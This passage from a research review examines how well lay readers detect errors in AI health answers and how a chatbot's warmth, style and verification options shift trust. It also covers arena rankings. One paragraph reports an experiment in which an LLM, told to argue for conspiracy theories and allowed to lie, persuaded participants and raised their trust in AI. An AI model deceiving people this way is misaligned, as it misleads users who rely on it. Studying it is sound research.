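In both experiments, participants trusted the faithful versions more. Among the online workers, however, the gap was only 0.20 points for a person of average dependency. Dependency here means a habit of relying on AI to solve problems and make decisions, which Ahmed and colleagues measured with a questionnaire. The more dependent people were, the less their trust varied with accuracy. For the second experiment, the regression coefficients give:

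predicted trust gap = 0.203 − 0.459 × (dependency − average dependency)

| Dependency score | Predicted gap between correct and incorrect versions |
|---|---|
| 1 point below average | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.20 |
| 0.44 points above average | 0 |
| 1 point above average | −0.26 |

A person one point below average in dependency would trust a correct version about two thirds of a point more than an incorrect one. At 0.44 points above average, the gap disappears. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that dependency scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points, so about a quarter of the participants may have been above that level. The negative gap in the last row is probably an artefact of fitting a straight line, since nothing in the theory explains why dependent people would trust the incorrect version more.

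For each extra point of dependency, trust in correct versions rose by about 0.36 points and trust in incorrect versions by 0.82, so the gap in trust between them was smaller among more dependent readers.

The first experiment appears to show a much larger accuracy effect, of 2.107 points, but this number is misleading. Ahmed and colleagues state that they centred dependency on its average, in which case 2.107 would be the gap for an average student. Yet its confidence interval is almost nine times as wide as the one in the second experiment, far more than the smaller sample can explain. An interval that wide is what one would expect if 2.107 were the gap for a student with a dependency score of zero, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The intervals suggest that the average score was about 2.5. On that reading, the gap for an average student was:

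2.107 − 0.399 × 2.5 = 1.11

This is still more than five times the gap among the online workers, who had twice as many errors to find. The questions may explain part of the difference. In the second experiment, two of the four trust statements were about AI tools in general (for example, "I trust AI tools"), and one wrong summary need not change a person's view of AI tools. Motivation may matter too, since the workers received 50 cents for comparing two medical documents line by line.

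Careless answering could also explain some of the link with dependency. A person who agrees with every statement without reading the texts will score high on dependency and report high trust in accurate and inaccurate texts alike. Only about 1% of participants gave the same reply to every item on a scale, but this check catches only the most obvious carelessness. Ahmed and colleagues also measured dependency without changing it, so they cannot show that relying on AI makes people worse at noticing errors. People who dislike checking things may use AI more.

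Ahmed and colleagues also put key passages in bold in half of the conditions, and in the second experiment the bold text covered all six errors. The bold text had no significant effect on trust and didn't weaken the influence of dependency on the accuracy gap. But their main table doesn't include the most natural test of whether highlighting helps people find errors, which is whether the accuracy gap was larger with bold text than without it for readers in general.

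### Errors that nothing on the page gives away

The largest experiment found the smallest gap between readers' judgments of right and wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, an acceleration calculation or the usual dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct medical answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the incorrect one gave 500 mg. The other doses in the incorrect answer were also several times too high. Both versions advised the reader to consult a healthcare professional.

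Across the three subjects, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and incorrect answers at 3.63. This difference is statistically significant because the sample is large, but it is only 0.16 standard deviations, and the difference in trust ratings is 0.08. These figures pool all three subjects, so the difference for the labetalol dose alone could be larger or smaller. Most participants also saw an indicator of the chatbot's confidence or its sources, which may have made their ratings depend less on the answer itself.

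Participants rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others and trusted them less. This caution is sensible, but it is response bias, because someone who distrusts all chatbot advice about drugs will doubt a correct dose as well as a wrong one.

Everyone in these experiments judged errors that somebody had planted or selected. Testing people on the mistakes that current models make unprompted would be more informative, but those are hard to collect. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to answer 30 medical questions from Reddit. Five physicians rated the answers for accuracy and potential harm, among other things, and ten lay people rated how trustworthy, clear and actionable they were. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the lay ratings were favourable throughout.

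This looks like a failure to detect differences in quality, although for Gemini, lay trust did rise with the physicians' accuracy ratings. The study offers little evidence about errors, because the physicians flagged an invented fact in only one of 450 ratings, which left the lay participants few outright mistakes to notice. There were also only ten participants, with an average age of about 25, too few to represent the public. Afolabi and colleagues would have needed far more questions, or much harder ones, to test how readers respond to these models' errors.

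### The results on one scale

D-prime allows a rough comparison between these experiments. For Denecke and Gabarron, the average rates of agreement give:

d-prime = z(0.75) − z(0.23) = 0.67 + 0.74 = 1.41

That is almost three times the figure of about 0.5 from the validity ratings in Shekar and colleagues' study. The table's last column gives the chance that a reader shown one right and one wrong answer would find the right one more convincing.

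| Experiment | Wrong answers | Approximate d-prime | Right answer more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denecke and Gabarron | Advice written to be inaccurate | 1.4 | 84% |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, article | Health myths | 0.9 to 1.2 | 73–80% |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, LLM conversation | The same myths | 0.4 to 0.6 | 62–67% |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, forum | The same myths | 0.3 to 0.4 | 58–62% |
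| Shekar and colleagues | GPT-3's own low-accuracy answers | 0.5 | 64% |
| Warren and colleagues | Planted errors, only one of them medical | 0.2 | 55% |

All these figures depend on the labels being correct and on the two bell curves behind d-prime being equally wide. They also pool everyone's ratings, which tends to lower d-prime when some people are much more sceptical than others.

For Denecke and Gabarron, the calculation counts a neutral rating as not accepting the advice. Counting it as acceptance gives acceptance rates of 86% for correct advice and 42% for incorrect advice, with a d-prime of 1.3, so this choice hardly affects discrimination. However, it shifts the response bias from almost none to a clear lean towards acceptance (c of about −0.45). Shekar and colleagues allowed only yes or no, so their participants' stronger bias may partly reflect the lack of a middle option.

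The values for the other two studies are the difference between mean ratings divided by the standard deviation. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero give standard deviations for each person's average over two texts. An average varies less than a single rating, so dividing by these standard deviations gives the upper figure in each range. The lower figure assumes that a person's two ratings were unrelated. The table omits the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues because regression coefficients alone do not convert to d-prime.

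The small number of wrong answers is a bigger problem than any of these assumptions. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used two false claims, Warren and colleagues used three incorrect answers, and Denecke and Gabarron used five. Using a few different errors could have changed the results considerably. In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, d-prime is about 1.9 for heartburn and 1.0 for the headache.

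The kind of error seems to explain most of the spread in results. Deliberately bad advice tends to be recognisably bad, such as an instruction to ignore a symptom. Well-known myths are also easier to spot than they look, because many readers have already seen them corrected. GPT-3's low-accuracy answers, however, were attempts at a correct answer, and some were debatable rather than wrong. An answer with an omission or a wrong dose reads just like a good one.

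Readers also do better when they can see, or have recently seen, something that contradicts the error. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey had probably just read a correct answer to the same problem, whereas each participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw one answer and had nothing to compare it with. But the weak result from Ahmed and colleagues' online workers shows that having a text for comparison is not enough if people do not compare carefully.

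How useful a reader's doubts are in practice depends on how often the answers are wrong, so none of the values in the table measures it. A third of the answers in the survey by Denecke and Gabarron were inaccurate. Suppose instead that 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that a reader accepts 75% of the correct answers and 23% of the wrong ones. Only 1.6% of the answers this reader accepts would be wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. But the reader would also doubt a quarter of the correct answers, and about six of every seven doubted answers would be correct. After enough false alarms, a person might reasonably start ignoring their doubts.

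### Do some readers detect errors better?

Readers who are better at detecting errors show a larger gap between their trust in right and wrong answers, not just lower trust in chatbots. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant association between trust and age, gender, health literacy or previous use of chatbots for medical advice, but they tested only whether these traits were associated with overall trust. If people with high health literacy trusted good advice more and bad advice less, the two effects could cancel out, leaving no association.

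The survey measured health literacy with only one question, which asked how confident people felt in understanding health information. Only six of the 115 participants felt unconfident, so the survey does not establish whether health literacy helps people catch errors.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero analysed true and false texts separately. Among the 146 people who read the LLM conversations, frequent users of LLMs did not rate either kind of text differently from infrequent users. People who said they knew more about LLMs rated the false texts slightly lower, but the correlation (−0.14) was weaker than the roughly 0.16 needed for significance with 146 people. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero could easily have missed a small benefit, so their conclusion that experience with the technology does not protect people is too firm.

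In Bangalore, 64% of participants with a university degree preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28% of those whose schooling had ended by grade 12. Raghunath and colleagues recruited everyone on one campus, where the graduates would have included researchers and engineers, and the group with less schooling would have included cleaners, drivers and kitchen staff. These groups also differ in income and in the medical care they are used to, so education may not have caused the difference in preference.

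Familiarity with a claim can help or mislead. The Polish participants found a text more credible when its content was less new to them, whether it was true or false. This helped them, because the false texts seemed newer to them than the true ones. In Bangalore, the familiar treatment was the wrong one, so the same habit would have led people towards it. Familiarity with a subject can also be a poor guide. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, participants who considered themselves more familiar with the topic were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

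In the same experiment, people who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Yet in a separate survey of 1,000 US AI users by Warren and colleagues, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of chatbot answers.

Medical training does not remove the problem either. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment in which clinicians, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Their d-prime was about 1.0, lower than that of the lay readers in Denecke and Gabarron. This does not show that nurses are worse judges than the public. The difference mainly shows how much performance depends on the material, since the two groups saw different errors and the clinical recommendations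 were probably harder to assess.

Older adults and patients are largely missing from this research. Warren and colleagues included people up to age 89, but the average age of the Polish participants was 29, and only 19 of the 563 online workers in the second experiment by Ahmed and colleagues were over 50. None of these experiments asked patients to judge advice about an illness they had at the time.

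## Does a fluent, confident or warm style raise trust in wrong answers?

Chatbot answers are often clear, detailed, confident and kind. Readers can notice these qualities even when they cannot tell whether a dose is right, and researchers suspect that this makes mistakes easier to believe. The evidence is strongest for friendliness. In two experiments, people accepted false statements more readily from a friendly, conversational chatbot than from a plain one, though only one experiment concerned health. A third experiment found no significant effect of warmth on trust. There is much less evidence on clear writing, length and confident wording, because researchers have seldom changed one of these while holding the others constant.

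Style can lead people to accept more wrong answers without making them any worse at telling right from wrong. Take the reader from the earlier worked case, who accepts 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and suppose that a friendly tone lowers this reader's threshold for acceptance by 0.3 standard deviations:

correct answers: z = 0.84 + 0.30 = 1.14, so the reader accepts 87%

wrong answers: z = 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, so the reader accepts 71%

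D-prime is still 0.59, but the reader now accepts 11 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 7 points more of the correct ones. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, the reader accepts about 7 more correct answers and 0.5 more wrong ones per hundred. Whether that leaves the reader worse off overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Researchers have to test a style on correct answers as well as wrong ones to show that it damages people's judgment rather than just making them more trusting.

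### Four possible mechanisms

Processing fluency is how easily a person reads and understands a text. Familiar and true statements tend to be easy to take in, so people come to treat ease as a sign of truth, and they rarely notice when it comes from short sentences or a tidy layout. If this explanation is right, rewriting a claim more clearly should make it more believable, whether it is true or false. It would be evidence against this explanation if readers found the clearer version easier to understand but no more believable.

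The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, gives a different reason why style might matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes the model's two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think hard about the arguments, and any change of mind tends to last. On the peripheral route, they rely on superficial cues, and the change is temporary. People take the central route only if they have both the motivation and the knowledge to weigh the arguments. A lay reader may care a great deal about a drug dose but lack the knowledge to assess the answer, and so have to judge it by its tone. Style should sway people who know little about a subject more than people who know a lot. The model would explain little here if style affected doctors and lay readers equally, or if it had no effect on people with no knowledge of the subject.

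The machine heuristic is a rule of thumb about what machines are like. It includes the positive belief that machines are accurate and objective, and the negative belief that they are mechanical and unable to make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A chatbot that makes small talk may gain trust by weakening the negative belief, without anyone thinking it more accurate. If this explanation is right, people's beliefs about machines must shift along with their trust. The explanation would also be doubtful if the same chatty style raised trust just as much in answers that readers thought a human wrote.

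Readers may also mistake empathy for competence. When an answer acknowledges their worry, they feel understood, and may infer that the writer has grasped their problem and that the advice is therefore sound. This inference is sometimes reasonable, because a doctor who has listened knows more about the case, but a stock phrase such as "that must be frightening" is no evidence of understanding or sound advice. This explanation would be wrong if readers found empathic answers kinder but did not trust them more.

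### A chatty assistant with false health claims

The most direct test with medical content is Liao and Sundar's experiment in *Chat but Verify* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026). They had 477 US adults try a health assistant that gave them false information. They preregistered the study, recording its design before collecting the data.

According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study, participants were aged 18 to 77 and believed they were testing a new product built on ChatGPT's technology. The assistant, named Aida, actually followed a script. Each participant submitted a question from a set of samples, and Aida displayed false health claims in the conversation for about eight seconds.

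Some of the claims were extreme. Liao gives the example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, and calls it ridiculous (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University news release).

The study varied Aida's manner and the options for verifying its information. The conversational version greeted participants, made small talk, referred back to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The plain version did none of this. Participants either had no way to verify the information, saw only a cue about verification, had to click a button to verify before they could go on, or could click the button if they wished. Combining the two versions with the four verification conditions gave eight groups of about 60 people.

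Participants trusted the conversational Aida more, even though its claims were false. Liao and Sundar assigned the versions at random, so the style caused the difference. But the conversational version combined small talk, memory for details and a typing effect, and the experiment cannot show which of these raised trust. Eight seconds is also a short time to think about a medical claim. If people rely on surface cues when they cannot weigh the content, style should have a larger effect during such a brief display than it would on someone rereading an answer at home.

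Liao and Sundar explain the result by the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and unfeeling, and support this with a mediation analysis. The analysis first estimates how much the style changed that belief, then how closely the belief is associated with trust among people who saw the same style. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the style's effect on trust that could have passed through the belief.

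Only the first step was tested by random assignment. The second is a correlation between seeing Aida as less mechanical and trusting it, and the trust could come first and lead people to describe Aida as less mechanical. The explanation also changed between versions of the paper. In a conference abstract on the same 477 participants, Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust to the social presence heuristic, which concerns the feeling of dealing with another person. Both explanations may be right, and the two feelings must overlap a good deal, but the data evidently fit more than one explanation of why the style worked.

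Век reports that the conversational style did not strengthen the belief that machines are accurate and objective. This fits the idea that people warmed to Aida without coming to think of it as a better source of facts. Asking users whether they consider a chatbot accurate could therefore miss the effect of its style.

Every participant saw false claims, so the experiment cannot show whether conversation also raises trust in correct answers. If it raises trust in both equally, Aida's manner made participants more trusting overall without changing how well they could tell correct answers from wrong ones.

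### What happened when people could check Aida's claims

On its own, the cue offering a way to check the information made almost no difference to trust. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes a "verify this information" button that did not work. Participants who did check found the information less credible, and their trust in Aida also fell.

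Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did and 61 did not. These two groups are not comparable, because those who checked may have been more suspicious of Aida to begin with. The group that had to check gives a fairer test, since its members had no choice.

An optional button for checking claims can help only the people who press it. If checking lowers a person's belief in a false claim by one point, and half of users check, average belief falls by half a point. The people who don't check may well be those who most need to.

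Checking Aida's claims also seems to have worked differently from the conversational style. According to the conference abstract, checking weakened people's belief that machines are accurate, while according to the later abstract, the style weakened their belief that machines are unfeeling. If so, a person who had checked the claims might still have found Aida pleasantly human but no longer relied on it to be right.

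The lack of correct answers also limits this part of the experiment. A good checking tool should lower trust in false claims and maintain or raise it in true ones, but a tool that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result with Aida.

### Warmth with right and wrong answers

Unlike the Aida experiment, *The Decision to Verify* tested right and wrong answers in both a warm and a neutral style, but its questions were not medical. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. A chatbot suggested the correct answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. Participants could also search the web or ask other chatbots.

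The chatbot produced the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the subject further. Participants chose the chatbot's wrong answers more often when the style was warm.

Whether people looked things up depended mainly on their existing attitudes to chatbots, such as trust, and less on the answers themselves, so warmth apparently did not work by discouraging them from checking. The researchers suspect that warmth sways people when they are unsure. The study's questions probably left many people unsure, because the researchers chose ones on which online sources conflict.

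This is good evidence that warmth can increase agreement with errors. It is less certain that warmth also makes it harder to tell wrong answers from correct ones. In the worked case above, an equal shift in the threshold raised acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of correct ones, only because the reader already accepted most of the correct ones. The same could explain a larger effect on wrong answers here.

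In *Personalized to Persuade*, a later study by the same three researchers, warmth did not have the effect they had expected. They told 429 people in the UK about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and kept 407 of them in the analysis. In the scenario, experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

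The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its style varied in two ways. In the warm style, it praised the participant's questions and used emojis. In the personalised style, it explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both styles, and some got neither.

Neither warmth nor personalisation significantly affected participants' emotional trust in the assistant or their trust in its competence. Each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone. Participants' confidence in the experts fell by roughly 7 points less with either the warm or the personalised version than with the plain one. The version that combined both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Decisions did not differ detectably between versions. In each, 54% to 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

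Other things being equal, participants with more trust in the assistant's competence moved further from the experts, while those with more emotional trust moved less far. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the decision, so they cannot say whether it affected how far participants moved. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the idea that a warm chatbot gets people to like it and then to agree with it.

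The experiment provides less evidence about errors. Neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, since the scenario was invented and the arguments on both sides were opinions. Nobody's health or money was at stake. Under the elaboration likelihood model, surface cues have the most weight when people have no prior knowledge of the subject, as was true of these participants, so the absence of a benefit from warmth counts against a simple version of the model. However, the arguments about a flood budget were easy for anyone to follow, unlike the evidence for a drug dose.

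The null result on trust also does not rule out a modest effect. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of warmth on persuasion only if the effect was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, and the test for trust was probably no more sensitive. Both this experiment and *The Decision to Verify* also compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. Participants in this experiment rated the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint, and the neutral chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* scored 4.78.

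### Seeming human, seeming capable and seeming to understand

Warmth may matter mostly at the lower end of the scale. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of four qualities. They varied warmth and competence for 58 participants, and cognitive empathy (inferring what someone is thinking or feeling) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for another 57. Each person had 18 exchanges with the chatbot about biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships, and rated it on seven-point scales.

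| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in perceived human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | not significant | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | not significant |

Increasing warmth from minimal to medium raised trust by 0.54 points, but increasing it from medium to maximal had no detectable further effect. This could explain why the flood experiment, whose neutral assistants were already fairly warm, found no effect on trust. It also suggests that making today's friendly chatbots friendlier would raise trust very little, though making them curt might reduce it.

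Anthropomorphism, the tendency to see a machine as human-like, does not seem to be necessary for trust. Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy.

The results for empathy partly support the idea that people mistake it for competence. Cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of a person's worries) raised both trust and perceived usefulness, but affective empathy (expressing shared feeling) raised neither. However, a chatbot that identifies what a person is worried about may also give a more useful reply, so the extra trust may not be a mistake. To test whether signs of understanding raise trust on their own, researchers would have to add them to an answer without changing its advice.

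Kadambi and colleagues did not vary whether the answers were correct. The large effect of competence may be reassuring, because a model prompted to be less capable and coherent probably gave worse answers, and people were right to trust those less. But a wrong answer from a current model is usually as coherent as a correct one, so sensitivity to coherence would not help a reader catch it. The participants were also young, with an average age of 21.

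### Clear, long and confident answers

Fluency is perhaps the mechanism with the least direct evidence, though it is the most intuitive. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers understood GPT-3's answers better than the doctors' and trusted them at least as much, but the answers differed in content as well as clarity. The flood experiment offers slight evidence against the mechanism, because warmth and personalisation each made the assistant's answers easier to read but, when used alone, made it less persuasive. Other features of the warm answers, such as the emojis, could have outweighed a benefit from easier reading. Yazan and colleagues found that the separate effects of warmth and personalisation were no longer significant after adjusting for readability and length, but they point out that such an adjustment cannot disentangle features that changed together.

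Polish readers in Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment found false health claims more credible in a chatbot conversation than in an article. This effect of format may have had nothing to do with how easy the text was to read.

Greater length did not help the assistant in the flood experiment either. Personalised answers were about 21 words longer than the others, and the extra words were analogies with no new argument. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding diluted the case against the experts. Length may persuade people only when it brings more apparent evidence. If so, the long answers of current chatbots could make errors more convincing by surrounding them with relevant and mostly correct detail. None of these experiments compared a long wrong answer with a short one containing the same error.

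Results on confidence depend on how the chatbot expresses doubt. Denecke and Gabarron's participants barely distinguished between confident and tentative wording. Yazan and colleagues report that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) with medical questions, explicit first-person statements of uncertainty lowered people's trust in the system and their agreement with it. Perhaps readers overlook a "may" or a "could" but notice when a chatbot says it isn't sure. Lower agreement is useful only if it mainly affects wrong answers, which requires the chatbot to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

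The table sorts the results by whether the answers were wrong. A dash means that none of these experiments tested the combination.

| Feature | Wrong answers | Answers in general, or with no correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational manner | Raised trust despite false health claims (Liao and Sundar) | – |
| Warm wording | Raised agreement on general-knowledge questions (*The Decision to Verify*) | Raised trust up to a medium level (Kadambi and colleagues); no significant effect on trust (Yazan and colleagues) |
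| Empathy | – | Cognitive empathy raised trust and affective empathy did not (Kadambi and colleagues) |
| Personalisation | – | No significant effect on trust or decisions (Yazan and colleagues) |
| Easier wording | – | Not separated from other features |
| Greater length | – | Not separated from other features |
| Confident wording | No clear effect (Denecke and Gabarron) | Admitting uncertainty lowered agreement (Kim and colleagues) |

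Only the top two entries in the middle column are causal evidence that a style makes people more likely to accept errors. They come from the two experiments with the most artificial errors, which were scripted falsehoods about health and wrong answers to quiz questions. The entry for confident wording is weaker evidence because Denecke and Gabarron's confident and tentative answers dealt with different medical problems.

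### When the content sounds right

A wrong answer can be convincing for reasons other than style. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and came away from those conversations with more trust in AI.

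Costello and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs persuade mainly by presenting large amounts of relevant evidence. If that also holds for health advice, ignoring the tone and concentrating on the arguments may not protect people. Someone who weighs the evidence carefully will still go wrong if it is false and they can't check it. However, the conversations studied were about conspiracies and were meant to persuade, whereas a chatbot answer with an unintended error about a drug is not.

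People also judge advice by whether it matches what they expect. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which someone asked for health advice. Participants believed the advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some saw intuitive advice, such as cutting down on saturated fat to lower cholesterol or going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others saw counterintuitive advice, such as eating full-fat dairy while cutting carbohydrates, or treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Landrum and colleagues considered both kinds of advice accurate.

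Participants rated the credibility of the intuitive advice at 3.46 out of 5 on average and the counterintuitive advice at 3.12. The source affected credibility about as much, with averages of 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. Intuitiveness made nearly twice as much difference as the source to whether participants thought the person should follow the advice. Landrum and colleagues' conclusion that the message outweighs the source therefore holds for following the advice, but not for credibility.

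The slant of the advice also affected how credible participants found it. In a third conversation, about egg freezing, they rated neutral advice 3.42 for credibility and advice that favoured starting a family by natural means 3.06. Advice that emphasised a woman's autonomy scored 3.34, close to the neutral version.

These results also count against the positive machine heuristic. Participants rated the AI sources as less competent than the human nurse and no less politically biased. People who were sceptical of doctors and medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was weak (0.18), and they did not rate ChatGPT any higher. If a general belief in the objectivity of machines were behind their view of the AI nurse, it should have raised their ratings of ChatGPT too.

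An AI's opinion can still affect how patients judge a doctor. In *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, Tutella (2026) describes an experiment in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex consulted an AI system for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed, and they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier when it disagreed. A second human doctor might have had the same influence, so the results may not reflect a belief about AI in particular.

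Landrum and colleagues did not test wrong advice, but their findings suggest which errors people are likely to miss. A mistake that agrees with common sense should be more credible than a correct answer that contradicts it, as with the antibiotics for colds that many people in Bangalore preferred. Intuitiveness mattered more when the stakes were high. The gap in credibility between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for cholesterol. Landrum and colleagues take this to mean that people rely more on gut feeling when they sense danger. But the intuitive advice about chest discomfort was also the cautious advice, so participants may have thought only that someone who might be having a heart attack should go to hospital. That view is sensible for people who cannot judge the odds, and it would protect them against false reassurance. Researchers could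 separate the two explanations by testing an emergency in which common sense favours staying at home.

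## Can lay ratings show which medical AI system is better?

Even if individual readers miss many errors, their combined ratings might still rank medical AI systems correctly. If thousands of people compare pairs of answers, and each person is slightly more likely to choose the more accurate one, their random mistakes should cancel out. This works only if nothing besides accuracy consistently sways the votes. A clearer or friendlier style can sway them, and collecting more votes does not remove its effect.

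### From votes to a ranking

Users of Compar:IA, a French government website, type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems and vote for the one they prefer. Researchers call such sites arenas.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA. They ranked the systems with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a score, s, and assumes that only the gap between two scores affects who wins:

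P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Two systems with equal scores each win half the votes, and a system whose score is 1 higher wins 73%. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, so it can rank two systems that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other systems connect them. Arenas usually rescale the scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a system with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a paper about another arena.

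The score sums up what voters prefer, whatever their reasons. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that arena rankings do not directly measure factual accuracy.

### How the less accurate system can win

Suppose that a system's score has two parts:

s = (weight of accuracy × accuracy) + (weight of style × style)

Accuracy here is the share of answers that are correct, and style is everything else readers like, such as warmth, clarity and layout. If accuracy has a weight of 1, a correct answer beats an equally well-written wrong one 73% of the time, which is better than readers managed in most of the experiments described earlier.

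System A is correct 95% of the time and System B 85%, so B makes three times as many mistakes. But readers prefer B's style, which adds 0.30 to its score:

sA = 0.95

sB = 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.15

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.20)) = 0.45

B wins 55% of the votes. A style advantage of 0.30 is not extreme. On health questions in Compar:IA, each standard deviation of additional bold text relative to the competing answer was associated with 36% higher odds of winning, or about 0.31 on this scale. The bold text may not have caused the wins, since better answers may also have contained more of it.

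Accuracy has so little influence because both systems are right on most questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions, where their answers differ only in style. Only A is right on 14% of questions, and only B on 4%. If people voted only on the questions that exactly one system got right, A would win about 56% of the time, but someone with medical knowledge would have to identify those questions first.

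More votes make the wrong ranking look more reliable, because they shrink the random error but not the bias. With 100 votes, A's share would usually fall between 35% and 55%, so A would have roughly one chance in seven of coming out ahead by luck. With 10,000 votes, its share would fall between 44% and 46%, and B would almost certainly win.

### How much do trust ratings reveal about accuracy?

The example may give readers too much credit. In the second experiment by Shekar and colleagues, high-accuracy AI answers had a mean trust rating of 4.26 (standard deviation 0.86), and low-accuracy ones had 4.06 (standard deviation 1.05). Dividing the difference by a pooled standard deviation gives a standardised difference:

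pooled standard deviation = √((0.86² + 1.05²) / 2) = 0.96

standardised difference = (4.26 − 4.06) / 0.96 = 0.21

From this, one can estimate how often a randomly chosen high-accuracy answer would get a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen low-accuracy one:

Φ(0.21 / √2) = Φ(0.15) = 0.56

Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. A high-accuracy answer would therefore outscore a low-accuracy one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

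The calculation assumes that the ratings are independent and follow bell curves. Real ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 5, so many pairs would tie, and the formula in effect splits the ties evenly. The estimate is also imprecise, because the difference in trust could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly half a point, which corresponds to 50% to a little over 60%.

Readers might do better than 56% in arena votes, where one person compares two answers to the same question. Some people rate everything generously and others harshly. These differences widen the spread of separate ratings but cancel out in a direct comparison. The result also depends on how readers are asked to judge an answer. When Shekar and colleagues asked whether an answer was valid, the same participants' replies implied a figure of 64%.

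Even a large gap in accuracy would be hard to see at 56%. Suppose that 90% of System A's answers are highly accurate, compared with 70% of System B's, and that their styles are equally appealing. A's expected share of the votes is:

0.50 + (0.90 − 0.70) × (0.56 − 0.50) = 0.512

Researchers would need about 14,000 votes for an 80% chance of detecting such a small lead. A style advantage of 0.05 for B on the Bradley-Terry scale would cancel the lead.

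### Three chatbots, five physicians and ten lay people

The study by Afolabi and colleagues includes real ratings from both physicians and lay people, none of whom knew which model had written which answer. The table compares the two groups' mean ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
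| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

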